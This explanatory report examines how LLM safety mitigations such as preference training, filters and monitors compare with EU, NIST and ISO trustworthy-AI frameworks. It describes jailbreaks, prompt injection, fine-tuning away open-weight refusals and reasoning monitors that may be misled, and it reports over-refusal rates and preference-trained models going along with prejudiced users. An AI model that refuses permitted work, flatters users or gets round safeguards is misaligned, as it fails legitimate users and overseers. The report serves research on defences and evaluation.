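# Trustworthy and safe use of large language models: what current mitigation methods leave undone

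## What do current mitigation methods do, and what do trustworthy-AI frameworks ask for?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by repeating such predictions. Chatbots, writing aids and coding assistants run on these models. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025).

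Developers, the organisations that train large language models, reduce harmful output in two ways. Training-time mitigation changes a model's data or training so that harmful text becomes less likely. Inference-time mitigation works while the model runs, for instance by filtering its answers. Public bodies and standards organisations have published trustworthy-AI frameworks, which set out requirements that an AI system and its makers should meet to deserve trust. How safe mitigation makes a system depends on how fully it covers these requirements.

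### Harmful content, systems and hazards

Harmful content is text from a model that can injure people or help someone injure them, such as abuse, incitement or instructions for a crime, though definitions vary. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) reviews 372 studies and sorts the content into toxic text, harassment, offensive language and biased text, noting that one passage may belong to several categories. The scheme fits insults and prejudice better than instructions, since a politely worded guide to poisoning someone has no obvious place in it. The review also found that most studies deal with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label and benchmark, and that few deal with harassment. This imbalance matters for safeguards because filters learn from labelled examples.

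A system consists of a model, which is the trained network, together with its filters, tools, interface, operators and users. The same model, if it occasionally invents a plausible legal citation, causes little damage in a game but a good deal of damage in a law office. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", meaning that risk can come from how people use a system and who operates it as well as from the technology.

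Safety engineers also distinguish between a hazard and a harm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, and the harm is the injury itself. Suppose a man asks a public chat service for a message that will frighten his former partner into withdrawing a complaint to the police. A service that would write this message on request is in a hazardous state even if nobody asks for it. The harm occurs when she reads the message and is afraid. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations.

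### Before the request arrives

Before the man types his request, the developer has usually applied several safeguards to the model. One is filtering the training data. Developers collect much of this text from the web, and it includes threats, hatred and manuals for crimes; Chen and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated slurs from such collections. A classifier, a program that assigns a label or a score to a text, checks the documents, and the developer drops those that score above a chosen limit. A model that has seen little text on a specialised subject can hardly reproduce it. Filtering therefore suits rare technical matter, such as work on dangerous pathogens, much better than the man's request, because intimidation takes no special knowledge and a model that has learned from novels and court reports can write a threat.

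For requests like his, developers rely on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Annotators then compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, say a refusal that suggests a lawyer over a threat ready to send. From many such choices a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r(x, y)*, in such a way that

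P(annotators prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A refusal that scores two points above the threat should thus win about 88% of comparisons. Finally the developer adjusts the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The term KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model before this step, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, training tends to push the model towards odd text that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a variant of this method, replaces many of the human labels with a list of written principles. Another variant, direct preference optimization, uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. All of these methods change how probable each answer is.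 The model becomes likely to refuse the man's request and unlikely to write the threat, but it can still write it.

Adversarial training goes after that remainder. Testers, or another model that the developer has set to the task, search for wordings that still draw a harmful answer. The developer adds each find to the training data, paired with the answer the model should have given, trains again, and the search resumes. In mathematical terms the aim is to choose the parameters θ that solve

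min over θ of the average, over requests x, of [ max over rewordings x′ of loss(θ, x′) ].

Nobody can compute the inner maximum over every possible prompt, so training uses the attacks that testers have found instead. It therefore protects the model mainly against attacks similar to those already tried. People commonly call these attacks jailbreaks, which Zhang and colleagues define as carefully crafted prompts that get around a model's built-in safeguards.

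### From the request to the answer

When the man sends his request, the model also receives a system prompt, which comes before his words. In it, the developer or the deployer (whoever puts the model to use in a product or an organisation) sets out the model's role and limits. A tutoring company might write that the assistant helps with schoolwork and declines everything else. The system prompt is easy to change because a new one needs no training, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. The model processes it as text, in the same stream as the user's words, and follows it only because training has made that likely.

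An input filter is another classifier, and it checks the request, usually before the model starts to write. Zhang and colleagues describe it as turning free text into a structured signal that can trigger an intervention. The operator chooses the score at which the filter blocks a request, and this choice is difficult. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a service receives a million requests, a thousand of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter stops 950 harmful requests and lets 50 through, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the blocked requests are harmful. A stricter setting would catch some of the remaining 50 but block more harmless requests. Harmless requests can also resemble harmful ones. For example, a woman who asks how to answer a threat from her former husband will use many of the same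 words as he would if he asked for help writing it. Fine-tuning involves the same trade-off, and a model's refusal of a harmless request is called over-refusal.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, often a second model, can scan this text. In the man's case, the model might write in its reasoning that the message is meant to intimidate a complainant, and go on to draft it. The monitor can then stop the answer or alert a person. The written reasoning may reveal a purpose that the finished answer does not, but it may not match the computation that produces the answer.

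An output filter checks the model's answer, either whole or piece by piece as the model writes it, and can cut it off mid-sentence. This check is needed because a request with nothing suspicious in it can still lead to a harmful answer. The survey by Zhang and colleagues separates explicit toxicity, such as swearing, from implicit toxicity, which relies on euphemism, sarcasm and shared knowledge. The explicit kind is easier to catch. A former partner would recognise "I know when you collect the children from school" as a threat, though it contains no word that a filter could match.

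Account enforcement acts on the user over days or weeks. The operator records flagged requests and, after enough of them or a single grave one, warns the user or limits, suspends or closes the account. This can reveal a pattern across conversations that each looked innocent. Like the filters and the monitor, account enforcement needs an operator to run it. If the man switches to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, he can run it without filters or accounts and weaken its refusals with further training.

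Developers stack these measures so that one may catch what another misses, which engineers call defence in depth. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in a thousand. But layers trained on similar examples tend to miss similar requests, so the real rate is likely to be higher.

### What the frameworks cover

Even if every layer works and the man gets nothing, the same service may give the next user a wrong dose for a child's medicine. The parents may find nobody to complain to, and the company may not have decided how often such errors are tolerable. The frameworks mostly deal with problems like these.

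The earliest of those in question came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission had appointed. It presented its guidelines in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a first draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

- *Human agency and oversight.* People can make informed decisions and keep control. A person may approve each decision (human in the loop), watch the system and step in (on the loop), or decide whether and when to use it at all (in command).
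- *Technical robustness and safety.* The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- *Privacy and data governance.* The makers protect personal data, look after its quality and integrity, and control who has access to it.
- *Transparency.* Others can trace and explain what the system does, and users know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
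- *Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.* The system avoids unfair bias, people with disabilities can use it, and its makers involve those whom it affects.
- *Societal and environmental well-being.* The benefit extends to future generations, and the makers take account of other living beings.
- *Accountability.* Somebody answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and injured people can obtain redress.

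Refusal training and filters belong mostly under robustness and safety, with some bearing on fairness where they suppress slurs and stereotypes.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It too lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Much of this overlaps with the European list. The larger difference is that NIST also describes how to manage risk, using four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities across the whole organisation. The other three apply to particular systems: Map establishes the context and who could be harmed, Measure assesses and tracks the risks, and Manage prioritises and acts on them. For the chat service, Map would include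 recognising that the man's former partner is at risk although she has never used the product. Measure would include testing how often the service produces intimidating messages, and Manage would include deciding what to do about the results.

In July 2024, NIST published a companion to its AI risk framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The right-hand column below compares each risk with the definition of harmful content given earlier. NIST did not make this comparison.

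| Risk | What it consists of | Is it harmful content? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes |
| 2. Confabulation | Confident but false statements that mislead users | Not in form, though a wrong answer can injure |
| 3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, recommendations of self-harm or illegal acts, hateful or stereotyping text | Yes |
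| 4. Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data | No |
| 5. Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that training and operation need | No |
| 6. Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, uniform outputs | In part |
| 7. Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, automation bias (trust in a machine beyond what is warranted), emotional entanglement | No |
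| 8. Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and opinion; large disinformation campaigns | In part |
| 9. Information security | Help with cyberattacks; new openings for attacks on the AI system itself | In part |
| 10. Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying, exposure of trade secrets | No |
| 11. Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Abusive imagery, including synthetic sexual images of children | Closely related, but images |
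| 12. Value chain and component integration | Untraceable third-party data or components, poor vetting of suppliers | No |

Of the twelve risks on NIST's list, only item 3 is about harmful text in general. Weapons information also counts as harmful content, as do parts of three other items. Even with these and abusive images included, half of the list is about other risks. One of NIST's examples is a confabulated summary of a patient's record. Such a summary can lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, yet it contains nothing that a filter for abuse or weapons instructions is designed to detect.

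The taxonomy of Chen and colleagues has similar proportions, though it is based on the research literature, some 200 papers. It sorts harms into five groups with fifteen subcategories. Two of the fifteen are "content-based harms" and the deliberate creation of harmful content; the rest range from energy use to effects on schools. Chen and colleagues catalogue studies but do little to weigh them, so their count shows how wide the field is but gives little indication of which harms are worst. They also list a harm caused by mitigation itself. People who label graphic or hateful text, so that models can learn to refuse, have developed symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress.

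NIST also notes that risks arise at the level of the model or system, a particular use, or a whole economy, and that a mitigation for one level may not work at another. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, its errors exclude the same people from all of those jobs, and checking individual answers would not reveal this. NIST's list leaves out risks for which no empirical evidence existed in 2024. It has also aged, because the finding that language models added little to a search engine in planning a biological attack refers to models from 2024 or earlier.

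ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Like ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, it follows a plan-do-check-act cycle. In planning, the organisation sets an AI policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their impact on individuals and society, and selects controls. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. The organisation then puts the selected controls into operation, checks how they are working through monitoring, internal audits and a review by senior management, and corrects any problems it finds before the cycle starts again. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation runs this cycle, but their certification does not establish that a given model is safe.

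### What is voluntary, and what has changed

All of these documents are voluntary, although a customer may require ISO certification in a contract. The seven European requirements still have their 2019 wording. The last step the European Commission lists is a self-assessment checklist from July 2020.

The American framework is the one that is changing. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise it and to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In mid-2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page had a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", but no new text had appeared by the autumn. On the same page, NIST announced an April 2026 concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure. The framework has kept its name, but since a website change in September 2026 it has been under a topic page with a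 new title, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), which is dated by the year the page was first published.

The instruction concerns the parent framework and does not mention the Generative AI Profile. If NIST carried the deletions over, they would affect at least three of the Profile's twelve risks: environmental impacts, harmful bias and information integrity. These risks would still exist even if they were removed from the list for political reasons. President Trump already revoked the executive order behind the Profile in January 2025. Because the framework may change, anyone who measures a safety programme against "the NIST framework" has to say which version they are using.

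### The charge of vagueness

Critics have long argued that documents of this kind bind nobody. A company can declare that it values transparency and fairness, then change nothing, without clearly breaching anything. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the European group, complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that its guidelines were deliberately vague and that the group had dropped its talk of "red lines", uses of AI that it would have declared off limits. The guidelines are indeed vague. "Unfair bias must be avoided" gives an auditor nothing to measure, and because the guidelines are voluntary, no company has to be audited against them.

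Others have since made parts of the frameworks much more specific. The July 2020 checklist, the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), turned the seven requirements into questions for developers and deployers, after a trial with more than 350 participants. In February 2026 a partnership under the US Treasury adapted NIST's framework for banks and insurers. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the partnership kept NIST's four functions and specified them in 230 controls, with examples of evidence for each. This version is not mandatory either.

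The EU's AI Act goes further on some points by placing binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to Chen and colleagues, the duties for models with systemic risk include adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity, and apply from August 2025. These duties recognisably derive from the 2019 requirements for robustness and accountability.

So the objection no longer holds for the frameworks as a whole, but a narrower version of it does. The new detail is mostly about procedure. One of the 230 controls is to develop an acceptable-use policy for AI, and another is to examine privacy risks and document the results. An auditor can check both, but neither sets a level of harm at which a product must stay off the market. NIST leaves that level to the risk tolerance of whoever applies the framework. A bank that satisfied every control would still have to decide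 for itself how many wrong or dangerous answers are too many.

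## How much harmful content still gets through?

The better models of 2025 and 2026 rarely give harmful answers when people ask for them plainly. In Anthropic's own tests, its Claude models gave harmful answers to between 0.2% and 3% of openly harmful requests. People who work to get past the safeguards succeed more often, and far more often with some models than with others. If a model is open-weight, they can remove most of its safeguards.

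### Plain requests

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a model on 720 harmful prompts with and without an input filter called Jev. The model answered 527 of them (73.2%) without the filter and 17 (2.4%) with it. Of those 17, 15 were among the 200 prompts from XSTest, a collection that sets harmful prompts beside harmless ones with similar wording. The other two were among the 520 from AdvBench, a well-known collection of blunt harmful requests. At the same setting, the filter missed 7.5% of the XSTest prompts and 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts, so a filter's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used.

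Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts. They call filtering inputs and outputs "a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks", but add that some attacks still defeat filters. It makes sense that filters do well against accidents, because nobody has worded the text to get past them. An abusive reply from a shop's chatbot, or a teenager's questions about dieting that drift towards starvation, will therefore look much like the examples from which the filter's classifier learned.

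Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports on a model's tests that accompany its release. Anthropic's main figure is the share of openly harmful requests to which a model responds harmlessly. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (August 2025) reports that this share rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for its successor. Figures for three later models appear in *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, and in *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows how often models responded harmfully to harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones.

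| Model | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |

Only the last two rows are closely comparable, because Anthropic changed its tests over time and added a category for illegal and controlled substances. Almost all of the difference between those two models comes from that category, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5% of the time. An overall failure rate of 2% can therefore hide a much higher rate on one subject.

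Newer models have not always been safer on such tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card, available online as *claude fable 5*, reports that responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. Anthropic fixed most of this by rewriting the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai, and left fixing it through training to later models. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than through the programming interface without a system prompt. People who use the model in another company's product may therefore get less protection, unless that company writes equally good instructions.

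The developer measured all of these rates itself, using prompts it chose, and most concern a single request and answer. The rates do not cover misuse split into harmless-looking steps.

### People who try to get through

Bengio and colleagues also plot how often attacks succeeded against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Each point is the developer-reported proportion of attacks that worked within ten attempts shortly after a model's release. The rate fell over this period but remained, in their words, "relatively high".

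The series measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The victim is usually the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, like the man who wants a threatening message. Prompt injection is mainly a danger for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, so the series is better evidence about hijacked agents than about users like him.

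More recent figures on both come from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best model tested, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier series because the attacks and the number of attempts differ, but they show that "relatively high" no longer describes the best models and is too mild for the worst.

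For attempts by users themselves, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026. Some 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in the hope of breaking their safeguards, and 157,308 messages succeeded, or 2.8%. Per attempt, the rate ran from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for the Nemotron model. Rates per attempt look small, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

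1 − (1 − p)^n.

Over ten attempts, 0.3% becomes 3%, 2.8% becomes 25%, and 11.4% becomes 70%.

The competition also shows that this formula is too simple. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. At a constant 2.8% success rate, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Successes must have clustered among people with more skill or patience, so an average rate overstates a casual user's chances and understates an expert's. Gray Swan's rates on weapons have the same problem. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and a 2.9% chance of breaking its biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan also found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

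Because attempts are cheap, the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards may be a better measure than the share of attempts that succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared how much an attacker would have to spend before a model dependably helped with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for under $300, which would not deter a serious attacker. The testers did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not show that nobody can. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use. A good part of the difference between models could therefore be reduced by adopting existing defences, without waiting for new research.

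### What several layers add

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a layered defence that runs from research to release and begins with closed test environments. Such a defence is much less effective if the failures of its layers overlap even slightly.

The three layers of the earlier example, which each miss one harmful request in ten, let through 0.1% if they fail independently. Now suppose that a further 2% of harmful requests defeat all three for a common reason, for instance because they use slang that none of the layers met in training. The share that gets through is then

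0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as much. A fourth layer of the same kind would hardly help, since it would bring the total down only to about 2.0%. Halving the common weakness would bring it to 1.1%. Under these assumptions a developer gains much more from layers that differ in their data and methods than from additional ones.

When SecureBio, an organisation that works on protection against biological threats, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, it found a case where one safeguard made up for the failure of another. OpenAI had supplied several variants of the model, some with the biological filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that testers asked these variants for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early variant without the filters rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused without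 filters. With the full safeguards in place, every variant refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of the requests even without the filters.

The outer layer blocked every answer here before it could reach a user. But a tester with access only to the finished product would have seen perfect refusal and would not have known that one of the layers behind the outer one had almost stopped working. The three-layer calculation requires a miss rate for each layer, which outsiders can measure only if the developer lets them switch layers off.

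### Languages with little training data

Several safeguards are likely to be weak in the same languages. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data, many of them spoken mainly in the Global South. A model that learned to refuse mostly from English examples may not refuse similar requests in other languages. Filters may also miss harmful text in the rarer languages, because people have labelled far less of it. Cleaning the training data is also harder when the text is in many languages and ideas of what is offensive differ between cultures.

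In *Section 8* of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, which is somewhat reassuring. But these languages all have tens of millions of speakers or more and a great deal of written text, so the result doesn't show how the model does in Swahili, let alone in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers and hardly any websites.

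Most of the people harmed are ordinary users rather than attackers. A teenager who writes about self-harm in a language that safeguards cover poorly may get a reply that the same service would have withheld in English. If a woman's former husband threatens her in that language, a filter is less likely to block the threats. When most test prompts are in English, the overall rate of harmful answers will barely reflect either case.

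### Refusing the wrong people

Safeguards also fail when they block harmless requests. The filter in the earlier example caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, but it raised about ten false alarms for each true one because only one request in a thousand was harmful. That ratio would barely change even if the filter caught every harmful request. It would improve only if the filter made fewer mistakes on harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about as many true alarms as false ones.

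Many available filters are much less accurate than the one in the example. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on about 8,800 prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of the harmful prompts but also 43% of the harmless ones. Another filter, WildGuard, flagged 89% of the harmful prompts and 8% of the harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, Llama Guard 3 would raise roughly 450 false alarms for each true one at those rates, and WildGuard about 90. A real service would probably see fewer, because the test included deliberately awkward prompts, such as misspelt questions. Even so, no operator could rely on such a filter alone to decide which requests to block.

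Huang and colleagues propose a filter that attaches a short warning to a suspicious request instead of blocking it. The model receives both and then answers or refuses. A false alarm makes the answer a little more cautious and 2% to 10% slower, but the user still gets one. However, whether a harmful request is refused depends entirely on the model. The filter also missed about 14% of the harmful prompts, more than WildGuard did.

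The rate of needless refusals depends on what people ask. In Anthropic's tests it was well below 1% (see the table above). Adding the Jev filter raised refusals of the safe XSTest prompts, which are designed to resemble harmful ones, from 1.2% to 10.8%. The highest rates are in biology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models from ten developers on 542 prompts written by specialists. Some of the prompts are hazardous, and others are benign but often close to the boundary. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026. In early November that share rose to 57%, while most other models changed little, so a model's published rate can be out of date within weeks.

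Opus 4.5's needless refusals occurred mainly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, according to *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*. They therefore fall mostly on people with harmless questions about these subjects, such as security engineers, emergency planners and charities that help victims of trafficking. The commentary finds the overall rate of 0.23% acceptable, partly because users can usually talk Claude out of a mistaken refusal. That helps honest users, but a liar can offer the same explanations.

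Developers sometimes knowingly accept false alarms. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cybersecurity, so its classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than the previous version, but refuses more legitimate ones too. The two kinds of error, allowing harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones, do not always move in opposite directions. Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and in the table Opus 4.6 does worse than Opus 4.5 on both kinds of error, though the change of tests may explain some of the difference.

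The error rates alone don't show which balance between harmful answers and needless refusals is better, because they don't measure how serious each harmful answer is. In a service with a million requests, a thousand of them harmful, Opus 4.6 would give about 7 harmful answers and 7,100 needless refusals, while Mythos Preview would give about 22 and 600. Most people would prefer Mythos Preview's result if the 15 extra harmful answers were insults, but not if one of them helped somebody poison a family. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines both errors in one score, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. This weighting is easier to defend because the index so far covers only harms that nearly everybody condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right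 answer is a matter of judgement.

### Models that anyone can download

Filters, monitors and account enforcement need an operator, so they don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without safety classifiers because a motivated attacker would run them that way.

A downloaded model keeps its refusals, since they are in the parameters, but further training can undo them because the knowledge behind a harmful answer is still there. Bengio and colleagues list several lines of research on making refusals or the deletion of knowledge permanent, and judge that none yet does so robustly. The developer also cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Hosting sites can take it down, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on other people's machines, and nobody has to install a corrected version.

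Filtering the training data holds up better against retraining, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which filtering out harmful material resisted retraining ten times as effectively as defences added afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, also calls careful data selection the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. But filtering works better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it can remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones. A filtered model can also still read any documents its user provides.

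Most people who run open-weight models mean no harm. A company that hosts one for its customers starts with only the protection trained into the model and has to add filters itself. Open weights let researchers examine a model and local developers adapt it to neglected languages, which could narrow the gap described above.

The danger from missing safeguards depends on what the models can do. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it was releasing, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its own "High" level of biological risk. The test was sensible and gave a fairly strong argument for that release, but the argument doesn't carry over to later and more capable models. Bengio and colleagues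 also argue that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than what was already available, can add up to a large increase in risk.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that downloadable models were less than a year behind closed models on prominent benchmarks. In July, Casper and Mindermann put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If the gap stays that small, downloadable models will be able to do in about a year whatever closed models can do today, but without the closed models' several layers of protection. Those safeguards therefore give hospitals, software makers and public authorities about that long to prepare.

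## Which requirements of trustworthy AI do the mitigations leave unmet or make harder to meet?

Refusal training and filters are designed to stop harmful content, and they do little for most of the other requirements in the European and NIST frameworks. A service that blocked every harmful request could still get facts wrong, give out a stranger's home address or rate one group's job applications below another's. In some experiments, these methods made the other requirements harder to meet.

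The table shows how the two families of mitigation affect each requirement. It splits the European requirement of technical robustness and safety into three rows, much as NIST does, because the mitigations affect the three parts differently. "Indirect" means that a method changes how well a system meets the requirement, for better or worse, without aiming to. Neither framework contains this comparison.

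| Requirement | Training-time mitigation | Inference-time mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (no harmful content) | Addresses it: harmful answers become less likely | Addresses it: filters block harmful requests and answers |
| Security against attack | Addresses it in part: adversarial training covers attacks similar to known ones | Addresses it in part: filters and monitors catch some attacks, but do not protect servers or stored data |
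| Accuracy and reliability | Indirect: training changes which answers the model prefers, and nobody need have checked the facts | Indirect: a system prompt can ask for caution, but a harm filter lets a politely worded error pass |
| Privacy and data governance | Indirect: the model may decline to reveal personal data that it has still memorised | Indirect: a filter can mask addresses, but monitoring means reading and storing conversations |
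| Fairness | Indirect: fewer slurs, but no guarantee of equal treatment | Indirect: filters block slurs, but may wrongly block some groups more than others |
| Transparency and explainability | Indirect: training shapes the model's stated reasons, which need not be the real ones | Indirect: a log can show which filter blocked an answer, but not why the model wrote it |
| Human agency and oversight | No bearing: refusals give nobody the means to step in | Indirect: a monitor can alert a person, if someone is there to act |
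| Societal and environmental well-being | Indirect: less abuse circulates, but training takes energy and exposes annotators to disturbing text | Indirect: less abuse circulates, but every extra check takes energy |
| Accountability | No bearing: training does not settle who answers for an injury | Indirect: records can serve as evidence, if the operator keeps them and lets others see them |

The two families of mitigations address only the requirements in the first two rows. Developers have other methods for some of the rest, such as giving a model access to a search engine or removing personal details from its training data. But they have to choose, pay for and test these separately, because safety work does not by itself make a model accurate or protect privacy.

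### Five aspects of trust before and after training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran an early test of whether training on human preferences makes a model more trustworthy in general. They trained four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset, in which annotators had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They tested each model before this training, after it had learned to imitate the preferred answers, and after a final stage of either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization.

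Only moral judgement clearly improved. When given descriptions of wrongful acts, the untrained models failed to recognise 56.8% of them as wrong, while the trained models failed on 38.3% or 40.3%, depending on the training method. Toxicity barely changed. Accuracy on a quiz about popular misconceptions fell by an average of 25%. Leaks of personal details that a user had asked the model to keep private rose by 12%, and agreement with stereotyped statements about social groups rose by 150%.

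Li and colleagues suspect that annotators' preference for helpful answers taught the models to go along with whatever a user says, including prejudiced claims and requests for someone's personal details. Toxicity may have stayed level because even some of the preferred answers were toxic. Of these, 5.7% scored as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected answers. The models therefore first learned to imitate some toxic text, and then to avoid the worse of two answers.

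These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The models were small, and the training data had no labels for privacy or truthfulness, whereas some developers were already adding their own safety labels. The rise in bias may also be partly an artefact of the scoring, which measures the share of statements to which a model answers yes, because an untrained model often doesn't give a clear answer. The pattern still makes sense, because preference training improved the quality that the annotators' choices rewarded and did not target the others.

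### Defences that raise other risks

A defence against a single, well-defined risk might have fewer side effects than general preference training, which is less targeted. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, tested 32 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, each with a defence against harmful output, bias or leaks of personal data. They trained 18 of these themselves, applying six methods to three base models. The defences' developers had published the other 14.

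Meng and colleagues compared each model with and without its defence on risks that the defence was not meant to change. They repeated each comparison five times and left out those where the risk was close to zero. Of the remaining 166 comparisons, 83 showed a higher risk with the defence, 45 a lower one and 38 no clear change. If the defences had no side effects, chance would have produced about eight clear changes at the threshold they used.

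Some of the clear changes counted are small, only 2% or 3% of the original risk, but others are substantial. In the smallest Llama model, for example, a defence meant to protect privacy raised the share of harmful instructions that the model failed to refuse from 37% to 50%.

Defences against harmful output did better than fairness or privacy defences. Among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained, they lowered other risks 17 times and raised them 9 times. Fairness defences lowered other risks 8 times and raised them 22 times, while privacy defences lowered them 12 times and raised them 11 times. The published models look worse. Across all three kinds of defence, other risks rose 41 times and fell 8 times, but these models differ in too many ways to tell why.

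Further training of any kind might disturb a model. To test whether this explained the side effects of defences, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a defence against one risk had raised another, and gave the same base models a similar amount of training on school mathematics instead. The second risk fell in two cases, and in the other two it rose less than it had with the defence. This suggests that the defences themselves caused much of the increase, though the test covered only four selected cases.

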